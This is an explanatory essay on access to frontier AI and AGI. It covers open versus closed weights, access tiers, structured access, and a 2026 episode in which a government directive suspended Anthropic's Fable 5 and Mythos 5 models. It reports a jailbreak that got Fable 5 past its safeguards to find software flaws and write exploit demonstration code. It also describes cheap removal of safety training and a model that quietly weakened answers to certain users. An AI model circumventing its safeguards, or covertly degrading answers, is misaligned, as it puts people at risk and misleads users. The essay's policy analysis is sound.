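# Who would have access to AGI: restricted core systems, public versions and the historical precedents

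## What it means to share or restrict AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does essentially all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build it, and if one succeeds, someone will have to decide who may use it. The company could keep the system for its own work, supply it to a government or to approved customers, sell the public a weaker or more guarded version, or publish it for anyone to copy. Developers have faced smaller forms of this choice for years. In 2019, for example, OpenAI held back a text-writing model for fear of misuse.

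The term AGI is nebulous, and some definitions set a higher bar than others. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) requires a system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The exact bar probably matters less for access than it seems to, because developers decide whom to let in by looking at particular abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping to design a pathogen, and a model may have those before anyone agrees to call it AGI. The way companies treat today's frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, is therefore already evidence, though imperfect, about access to AGI.

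### Weights, compute and safeguards

An AI model stores what it learns from data in a very long list of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, so developers guard them.

Compute is the hardware and computing time used to train or run models. A chokepoint is a scarce input that a few actors control and that everyone needs to make or use a technology. Advanced chips are the usual candidate for a chokepoint in AI because nobody can copy a chip the way they copy a file.

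An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people use the model through the developer's service, if at all. The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that equals it. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that this lag was under a year. People often call open-weight models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that open source traditionally also covers the training data and code, which many developers don't release.

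A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the processors for DeepSeek v3, a large Chinese open-weight model, cost about $256,000, not including servers. Renting hardware by the hour is often easier.

Most models that the public uses come with safeguards, meaning training and filters that make a model refuse certain requests or pass them to a weaker model. Some safeguards are in the model's weights and others are in the software around it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore distinguishes a model from a system, which combines one or more models with other parts such as content filters. Two systems that use the same model can respond differently to the same question.

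Safeguards work best while the developer keeps the weights. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a developer that hosts its own model can still monitor use, slow down heavy users, cut off abusers, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model after release. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safety training cheaply. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that did this to a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of compute.

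### Who can have access

An access tier is a class of users who get the same capability under the same conditions. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from systems that outsiders may not know exist to systems that anyone can download in full. Those levels mostly describe the technical means of access, but sorting access by who gets it gives a similar range.

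| Who has access | Usual terms | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Fewest safeguards, widest permissions | Everything |
| A government | A contract or a law sets them | Depends on who holds the weights |
| Vetted partners | Checks on identity and purpose | Can monitor use and end it |
| Paying customers | Standard safeguards, a charge for use | Can monitor use and end it |
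| Free users | Standard safeguards, tight limits | Can monitor use and end it |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | A licence that is hard to enforce | Almost nothing |

Internal deployment, the first row, is the least visible to outsiders. It means a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it ever sells the model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe staff working with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. Stix and Pistillo (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced future systems to be used first inside the companies that build them. A developer's internal lead is the time between its own use of a capability and the release of that capability to outsiders.

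Developers may offer vetted partners a trusted access programme, which relaxes safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. They can also vet applicants just to decide who gets free use. *After the Award* (2026), a study of academic access to frontier AI, covers both kinds of programme, including Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program and several schemes that award credits.

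Models can leak from a restricted tier to the public. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to academics and others case by case, and a week later they were on a public file-sharing network (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, *Democratising AI*, 2023). Developers now usually decide who belongs in which tier. Toh and Jain would have regulators decide instead, allowing open weights for models used in teaching and requiring that users of frontier models be identified and their use recorded.

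### Ways of making a public version

A restricted core system is one whose full capability is available only to its developer, a government or approved users. The public derivative is the version everyone else gets. Suppose a company has trained a model, M, that can run a month-long drug-discovery project without supervision, find unknown flaws in software, and keep a shop's accounts. A pharmacologist at a small university and a shopkeeper both want to use it.

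The company could offer them a smaller model, perhaps made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The shopkeeper may notice no difference. The pharmacologist would get decent answers to single questions, but a longer project would go wrong in its second week. The smaller model would, however, run on modest machines. According to Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1 model fit on one processor, and a small one runs on a personal computer. Shrinking a model is a crude safety measure, though, because it removes harmless abilities along with harmful ones.

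The company could instead serve M's own weights behind safeguards. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as its more restricted Claude Mythos 5.2. The shopkeeper again loses nothing. The pharmacologist may lose the part of M she came for if a filter blocks her questions about toxicity because they resemble a poisoner's, and she then has to apply for trusted access. Attackers also still get past safeguards at a high rate, according to Bengio and colleagues.

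With a delay, both of them get all of M, but later. How much the delay hurts them depends on what happens in the meantime. If the company spends six months using M to build a better model, the public gets M at about the time it stops being the best, and a drug firm with early access may already have filed the patents. In a slow field, six months would make little difference to the pharmacologist.

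A ration or a high price limits how many answers a person can get without making each short answer worse. Ten questions a day are plenty for the shopkeeper. On hard problems, a ration also reduces capability, because a model can solve more complex problems when it uses more compute to answer. A company running thousands of copies of M for a month can attempt work that nobody can attempt with ten questions a day.

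M might reach the public only inside a narrow product, such as a bookkeeping program that declines all other requests. *Structured Access* (Shevlane 2022) gives the example of a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that answers only questions about mathematics. At the extreme, people receive selected results and never use the model themselves. In 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions of protein structures associated with COVID-19 before it had built any interface for them to use. The pharmacologist could accept that arrangement if the results covered her protein.

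Exclusion by nationality applies regardless of the task. If the shopkeeper and the pharmacologist live in an excluded country, they get nothing or a lesser version, while a competitor across the border has full access to M. A company can enforce such a rule when users log in, though some will get round it. Once it publishes the weights, it can rely only on the licence, which is weak protection. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the terms forbade it.

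A single public version can combine several of these. Free users might well get a small model, with safeguards, a daily limit and a delay.

### Use, possession and benefits

Someone who wants AGI "shared" may mean that everyone should be able to use it, that everyone should be able to have a copy of its weights, or that everyone should benefit from it. People who can only use the model depend on the developer's continued permission, whereas someone with the weights and the hardware to run them can alter the model, keep private data on their own machine, and continue using the model after the developer stops offering access.

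People can benefit from an AI system without having access to it. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for drug discovery, which few people need and which a malicious user could use to find poisons. A designated laboratory could run the tool under controls, while the medicines went to anyone who needed them. Companies could also share their profits. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, they would bind themselves to donate part of their profits if a year's profits passed some large threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, similarly divides the options for sharing between countries into resources, access and profits.

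Access to a model does not give people a say in how the technology develops. Shevlane argues that publishing a model lets each person use it but gives them no power over how others use it. Publication may not make power more equal in the ordinary sense either. Shevlane compares it to making handcuffs widely available, which helps the police, who have the legal authority to use them, but does not give other people the power of arrest.

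Arguments about access often confuse a forecast, whether the strongest systems will be open to everyone, with a judgement, whether they should be. A person can expect restriction and oppose it, or favour restriction and expect it to fail. Google researchers once withheld the code for a technique that imitates artistic styles, citing possible misuse, but according to Seger and colleagues a single outsider reproduced it within 11 days and then published the result. The forecast still matters to the judgement. If rivals can rebuild a model in a few months, withholding it only delays them by that long, so the case for withholding it depends on what people can do in that time.

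### From open publication to structured access

In 2017, when most leading laboratories published much of their work, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* whether more openness would be good. He described openness as varying by degree along many dimensions, so that a laboratory might publish its code and conceal its plans, or the reverse. He expected mostly good effects in the short run, since free software reaches more users at little cost, though forcing every laboratory to be open might weaken the incentive to invest. He found the long run harder to judge. If rivals share code and science, the race to advanced AI could be so close that no laboratory could use a safety method that slows its work or reduces performance and still win. But openness also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits. Bostrom favoured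 letting outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's goals, but considered openness about code and capability a complex trade-off.

OpenAI tried a middle course two years later. GPT-2, which it announced in February 2019, could write coherent paragraphs, and the company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It released the model in four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters (roughly, weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the model under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account, found minimal evidence of misuse. It also noted that an outside group had by then published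 a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. The lack of observed misuse is hard to interpret, because GPT-2 may have been fairly harmless anyway, and the report conceded that the most capable potential abusers, such as governments, were the hardest to observe.

Software is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use. Under structured access, the approach Shevlane set out in 2022, a developer lets people use the tool but keeps the information to itself. This takes two sets of controls. The first governs who may use the system and for what. With GPT-3, for example, OpenAI allowed extracting keywords from a passage, banned generating spam, and decided case by case whether to allow generating social media posts. The second stops users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the first. Shevlane did not count the GPT-2 release as structured access,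 because the smaller versions were worse at most things and OpenAI could not take back what it had published. He acknowledged the objection that structured access concentrates power in the developer, and answered that governments or independent bodies could set the terms.

Since then, developers have kept many of their strongest models behind interfaces of this kind. However, Meta and several Chinese companies have published the weights of powerful models, and in 2025 OpenAI released open weights for the first time since GPT-2. In 2026, companies began to let only approved users have the versions of their best models with the fewest safeguards.

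## How access to the strongest models was divided in 2026

In early April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not offer to the public. The model was very good at finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let attackers break in. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to roughly 50 organisations so that they could repair their own code before attackers had a tool as good. By the start of June these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

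On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos. They were in more than 15 countries, and some worked in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose organisations for which an attack on their software could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, so at most about one in a thousand of them had Mythos. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse.

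OpenAI ran a similar system. It offered vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, and later a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards, which security researchers could use to find bugs, study malware and analyse attacks. It also formed a consortium for its cybersecurity model, called Daybreak. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Until June, the two companies decided for themselves who got access.

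### The executive order

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that gave the government a part in these decisions. It concerns "covered frontier models", which are those whose cyber capabilities pass a certain threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified testing process. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to select those partners. Developers take part voluntarily, and nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing.

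The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public waits longer than a month if the developer then gives those partners a head start. An earlier draft had allowed the government 90 days. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of worries about American competitiveness, and the final version reduced the period to 30 days, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft.

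The order also created a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate to find vulnerabilities and distribute fixes. While the government prepared to review access for other users, it told officials to help small operators, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

### The June directive

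On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for Glasswing partners. The timing is a little surprising, because a week earlier Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, and that it set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. According to aicentral's newsletter article *Grounded*, developers complained about hidden restrictions on what Fable could do, and Anthropic apologised.

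Fable 5 was on sale for three days. At 1:15 pm on Friday 12 June, officials telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take down its most advanced models, citing a national security concern that they did not define, people briefed on the discussions told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). At 5:21 pm the government imposed export controls, which are legal limits on supplying a technology to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Citizens of allied countries were not exempt (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026).

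Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all of them, including Americans. Other developers could face the same difficulty. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for establishing users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

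The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The researchers used it to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

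If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and officials gave no details in their letter that anyone could use to check it. But the Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Commerce Department's own testing of Fable had not revealed significant concerns, which is consistent with Anthropic's conclusion.

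The dispute was also about how secure a model has to be before the public may use it. Anthropic thought that no developer could yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. It distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a class of dangerous behaviour, and said that nobody had found a universal one for Fable 5. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new models almost entirely. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a clear and transparent process for doing so.

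There was no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first criterion.

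The government relaxed the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). For a few days, these institutions had the less guarded version while the public had neither version. The institutions' names remained undisclosed, according to *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), a set of requests for government records by the advocacy group Protect Democracy.

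On 30 June the government lifted the export controls on both models, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and significant compute for testing and research.

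Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Although the export controls on both models had formally ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on 30 June about restoring access to Mythos 5 for the remaining Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. Allied governments wanted a say in such decisions. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios's *AI+ Government* that trusted and strategic partners should be part of the process, so that countries apply similar standards instead of having something imposed on them.

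### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI's next model also reached selected customers first, but without an export control. On 26 June the company announced GPT-5.6 in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, and offered all three only to a small group. It did so at the government's request, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). According to TechSpot (2026), the administration hoped that a staggered release would let US intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

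OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners, and the government approved each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Approved organisations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards, according to the newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

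The limit also covered Terra, the middle model, which performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. GPT-5.5 was already widely available, so holding Terra back did little to keep new abilities from attackers, while ordinary customers went on paying more for similar performance. OpenAI wrote that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners.

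OpenAI began releasing Sol to the general public on 9 July, after the administration approved it (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI had voluntarily agreed to the preview, which lasted 13 days. But the government had forced a competitor's best model offline two weeks before the preview began, and OpenAI could hardly have ignored that when officials asked it to wait.

### Who chose the trusted partners

On 14 July the White House and several departments launched the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle. In the official announcement, the White House (2026) describes a system for receiving and checking reports of vulnerabilities and getting the vulnerabilities repaired. The announcement contains nothing about choosing who may use a model.

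Three days later CNBC published a different account in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could have the latest models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. According to Quartz's summary of the CNBC report (2026), one source said Gold Eagle would have authority over the choice of partners. Anthropic would then need approval for its Glasswing partners and OpenAI for its Daybreak partners.

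A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves model releases and said that companies deal with the government voluntarily. Quartz quoted the official as saying that companies alone decide when to release a model and how widely.

The denial is correct about the formal rules in the executive order. But the order invites developers to select trusted partners together with the government, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had just supplied models to users the government had cleared. Officials probably had a great deal of influence over the early lists in June and July. The claim that they gained standing authority over every list through Gold Eagle comes from anonymous sources, and nothing in the published documents supports it.

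Other companies were also cooperating. On 21 July, Google announced that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). On 4 August, officials met AI companies at the White House to discuss the review framework that the executive order had called for. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies agreed to the framework but the administration did not plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling".

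Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it has no clear definition of either. During the 30-day review, employees would have limited access to the model, which would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. It was unclear who would count as a trusted partner or whether any foreign government could be one.

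The framework does not cover open models. This is odd if the aim is to catch dangerous abilities before they spread, since open models are the ones a developer cannot recall or repair afterwards. But it also means the government has not used this framework to stop anyone from publishing a model.

### The rules at the end of the year

The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended on 30 June, and the public has had GPT-5.6 since July. The remaining limits on access are mostly voluntary. The White House finalised its review framework in August but had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Companies were meanwhile competing to become trusted partners under a programme that outsiders found hard to understand, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

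On 29 September six AI companies signed a further agreement with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and is also voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). These measures could affect how carefully a company handles its models, but they do not determine who may use them.

The companies therefore still decide who gets access. Anthropic takes applications for its current restricted model from security teams and life scientists, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists no nationality condition. However, the government has shown that it can impose such a condition within an afternoon.

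### One model, two versions

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. The two share one underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. When it brought back Fable 5, Anthropic explained how such safeguards work. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check the requests and the answers, and the full model responds if the exchange looks safe. If a classifier detects a potentially harmful cybersecurity task, it blocks the response, the user gets a notice, and a weaker model handles the request, which for Fable 5 was Claude Opus 4.8.

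Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to speed up a payment system, and then to search the same system for ways a thief could get in. The full model would do the first job. The second request could be honest, since the programmer may want to fix the weaknesses, but a thief could send the same one, so the classifier would probably block it. The programmer would then have to rely on Opus 4.8, which might refuse, or ask for trusted access.

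Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. With this safety margin, a small classifier error or a minor jailbreak is likely to let through a harmless request before a dangerous one. A wider margin makes the model safer but more annoying to use, and Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than in any earlier launch.

OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-5.6 examined each answer while the model was still writing it, and in higher-risk cases they could pause the answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation. If the larger model judged the answer unacceptable, the user never saw it. OpenAI could also review a customer's other conversations for signs of persistent misuse, because a single technical question often looks the same whether an attacker or a defender asks it.

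Some users can avoid these filters by getting verified. Security teams apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists to its Life Sciences Verification Program. The cyber programme covers restricted versions of Mythos 5.2 and of the less powerful Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Prices for approved users of Mythos 5.2 start at $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $40 per million it produces. By default, these users must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Checking an organisation's identity and purpose before it starts work is much easier than checking every consumer's nationality at once, as the June directive would have required.

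For most work, the public loses little or nothing by using Fable 5.2 instead of Mythos. Anthropic lists results on 14 tests. On ten of them, including software engineering, office work, web searches and robotics, it gives only Fable's score, because the two versions differ only on tasks where the safeguards intervene. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Fable also beat the other leading models in the comparison on most of the tests where Anthropic reports its score.

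The exceptions are two cybersecurity tests and one in protein design. For these, Anthropic gives scores only for Mythos (76.3% and 89.6% in cybersecurity and 85.1% in protein design), so it is unknown how much performance the public loses. Opus 5.5 with its safeguards removed scored 67.6%, 81.3% and 82.6%. The public version of Opus has safeguards, so it would presumably score lower. These figures cover only models that the companies have released in some form, not stronger ones they may be using internally.

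The division was much cruder in the spring. From April until 9 June the public could not use Mythos Preview at all, even for bookkeeping or translation, because Anthropic did not yet have filters it trusted to separate dangerous uses from the rest. Once it believed it had such filters, it could offer nearly everyone the same model and withhold only certain kinds of help.

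## The case that the strongest systems will be held back

In late 2026 the public could buy access to almost everything the best announced models could do. Many people who write about AGI expect this to end, and they give five reasons. Some abilities are too dangerous to sell. A system that can do research or run a business may earn its owner more if the owner uses it privately than if it sells access. Selling access also helps rivals catch up and uses up scarce computing power. Finally, governments will want to keep a decisive military asset for themselves.

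These arguments are independent of one another, and they are reasons to withhold different capabilities from the public. Developers who fear misuse have a reason to keep hacking skills from strangers, and if they fear rivals, they have a reason to keep research skills even from people who mean no harm.

### Four versions of the forecast

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge into it more or less voluntarily, perhaps as defence contractors, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. Companies would sell civilian applications once the most dangerous period had passed. Open models a couple of years behind the best would spread some of the benefits.

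*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company called OpenBrain. In January 2027 OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that triples the speed of its research into better algorithms. It cites the dangers as its reason for not releasing Agent-2, but it mainly wants the model for its own research. It also keeps the successor, Agent-3, for internal use. In July, when other American companies release models nearly as good as OpenBrain's were in January, OpenBrain sells the public Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper. The authors have since moved their dates later.

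*The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), by Delaney and Acharya, argues that the gap between what companies' internal and public systems can do could widen, and that companies may never release some important systems. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it planned not to release that model for months.

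*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) mainly recommends that states keep model weights and weapon-making abilities away from terrorists and rogue states, much as they do with nuclear material. It also predicts that if one state tries to monopolise advanced AI, its rivals will sabotage the attempt.

Many AI researchers also expect the strongest systems to be restricted. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal, a fifth expected a public release, and the rest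 thought it would depend on the company or the government. The researchers were not a random sample (182 were invited), so the interviews are better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common their views are.

### Abilities too dangerous to sell

Hendrycks and colleagues think a technology should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but that access should be limited if it helps attackers more and the damage could be catastrophic. They put much of biology and infrastructure in the second group. An engineered virus can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure, and a power company may run software with known flaws for years because it can't shut down its systems to fix them.

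One objection is that a company can withhold an ability without withholding the model, as Anthropic did when it sold Fable 5 behind filters. Even OpenBrain does something similar with Agent-3-mini. An outside evaluator finds that the model, after some extra training on biological weapons data, could guide an amateur through designing a weapon. OpenBrain sells it anyway, because users can't retrain a model that stays on the company's servers, and the model's safeguards are very hard to get past.

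But a filter has to work better as the possible harm grows. Stopping 99% of attempts may be good enough against ordinary hacking, but with engineered pandemics the remaining 1% could be far too many. Some dangerous abilities are also hard to separate from useful ones. A system that can plan and carry out a year of legitimate biology could probably plan a year of harmful biology too, and that planning ability is much of what customers would pay for. So danger is a good reason to expect delays and guarded public versions, but a weaker reason to expect companies to keep whole systems from everyone permanently.

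### Using the system instead of selling it

Delaney and Acharya ask why a company would give competitors the tools that speed up its own research. *How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the argument to businesses outside AI. Its main example is financial trading. If one firm has a model that can predict how a share price will react to an earnings report, it profits until the price moves. If a second firm gets the same model, the price moves sooner, and the two firms together earn less than the first did alone. A developer that sells the model to both destroys some of its value, and the customers keep part of what is left. The essay puts the trading industry's net revenue at about $200 billion a year and suggests drug discovery as another business that AI companies could enter.

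In most work, unlike in trading, AI remains useful when competitors have it too. An accountant who uses it to prepare tax returns still benefits when other accountants do the same. AI companies also know little about most industries. A researcher at a leading lab told Field and colleagues that this gave the labs "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world. A company that sells access can earn money from thousands of industries without learning how any of them work.

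A real AGI would reduce that problem, since by definition it would have most of the expertise its developer lacks. But the developer would still lack other assets, such as a mine, a hospital licence or loyal clients. The argument for holding back the system is therefore strongest for AI research, where the developer already has the staff and equipment. It is fairly strong for trading and looks weak for most other businesses.

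Companies could also sell finished products without selling the model that runs them. According to Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, the best choice depends on how far a company is ahead of its competitors. A company with a long lead should sell its model at a high markup, and one level with several rivals should sell products built on the model. A company with a narrow lead may do best to keep its newest model for itself and build products that nobody else can.

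*The Model is the Product* quotes a bolder forecast from Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks. He predicted that within two to three years, closed developers would stop selling access through APIs, the interfaces that let other companies build software on a model. He made the forecast by early 2025, so the period it covers has not ended, but Anthropic and OpenAI both still sell API access. A subtler option is to keep supplying competitors but on worse terms. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) sets out a formal model of when that would be profitable. It assumes a single dominant supplier, but the market had three large ones in April 2026, so a badly treated customer could go elsewhere.

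### Sales that help rivals

In the interviews, 12 of the 25 researchers mentioned competitive advantage, making it the most common reason. A rival with access to a model can distil it or use it to help with research. In February 2026 Anthropic complained of "industrial-scale" distillation by three Chinese labs, according to The Economist's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026). Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that leading models lose their commercial value once open models, mainly Chinese ones, have copied them. If so, a developer has a financial motive to restrict access, whatever it believes about safety.

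Anthropic has already restricted help with language-model research in a model it sells. When it released Fable 5, it secretly weakened the answers given to users who seemed to be doing such research, according to *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. After a backlash, Anthropic began telling users when it did this, but it kept the restriction. The article compares this to Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools. The case supports both sides, because Anthropic withheld the ability that forecasters most expect companies to keep for themselves but left the model available to everyone else.

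Withholding a model protects a lead only if rivals can't get the same help elsewhere. If a competitor already sells an equally good model, a developer that withholds its own loses sales and gains very little. Three of the researchers doubted that companies could keep their advantages at all, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets, and other people make the same discoveries.

A short lead could still be worth protecting if AI makes research much faster. The developer can also sell a model that is less useful for competitors to copy. One PhD student expected companies to train a large model, never release it, and distil it into cheaper models for customers.

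### Scarce computing power

Computing power used to serve customers can't be used for research. Ten of the researchers gave this as a reason to expect companies to use their strongest systems internally, and one suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. The shortage of compute already affects customers. By April 2026 Anthropic had limited how much they could use Claude at busy times, and it charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for its best public model. The Economist took the price as a sign that Mythos needed far more computing power, and noted that a closed release let Anthropic add customers only when it had the capacity to serve them.

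*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives figures from Anthropic's filing for its public share offering. Paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. OpenAI seems to have moved in the other direction, with research and development taking about three quarters of its compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. The two companies therefore show no common trend towards giving paying customers a smaller share of compute.

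Sales also pay for more chips. A company that gives up some research this year to serve customers may be able to afford much more research next year. But new data centres take time to build. Gan cites forecasts that AI will go from automating coding to outperforming top experts in about 9 to 18 months. If that is right, chips that arrive two years later will be too late to affect who leads, and a developer that expects such rapid progress would want to keep its existing computing power for itself.

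### When a developer would stop selling

An example with invented numbers combines the arguments about value, rivals and compute. A developer has 100 units of compute for the year and can use each one to serve a customer or to do its own research. The keenest customer would pay $20 million for a unit. Each further customer would pay slightly less, down to $10 million for the hundredth, and the developer can charge each of them the full amount.

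If a unit of research is worth $10 million to the developer, the developer sells all 100 units. At $15 million, it sells 50 units to the customers who would pay more than that and keeps the other 50. At $20 million, it sells none, because no customer would pay more than that.

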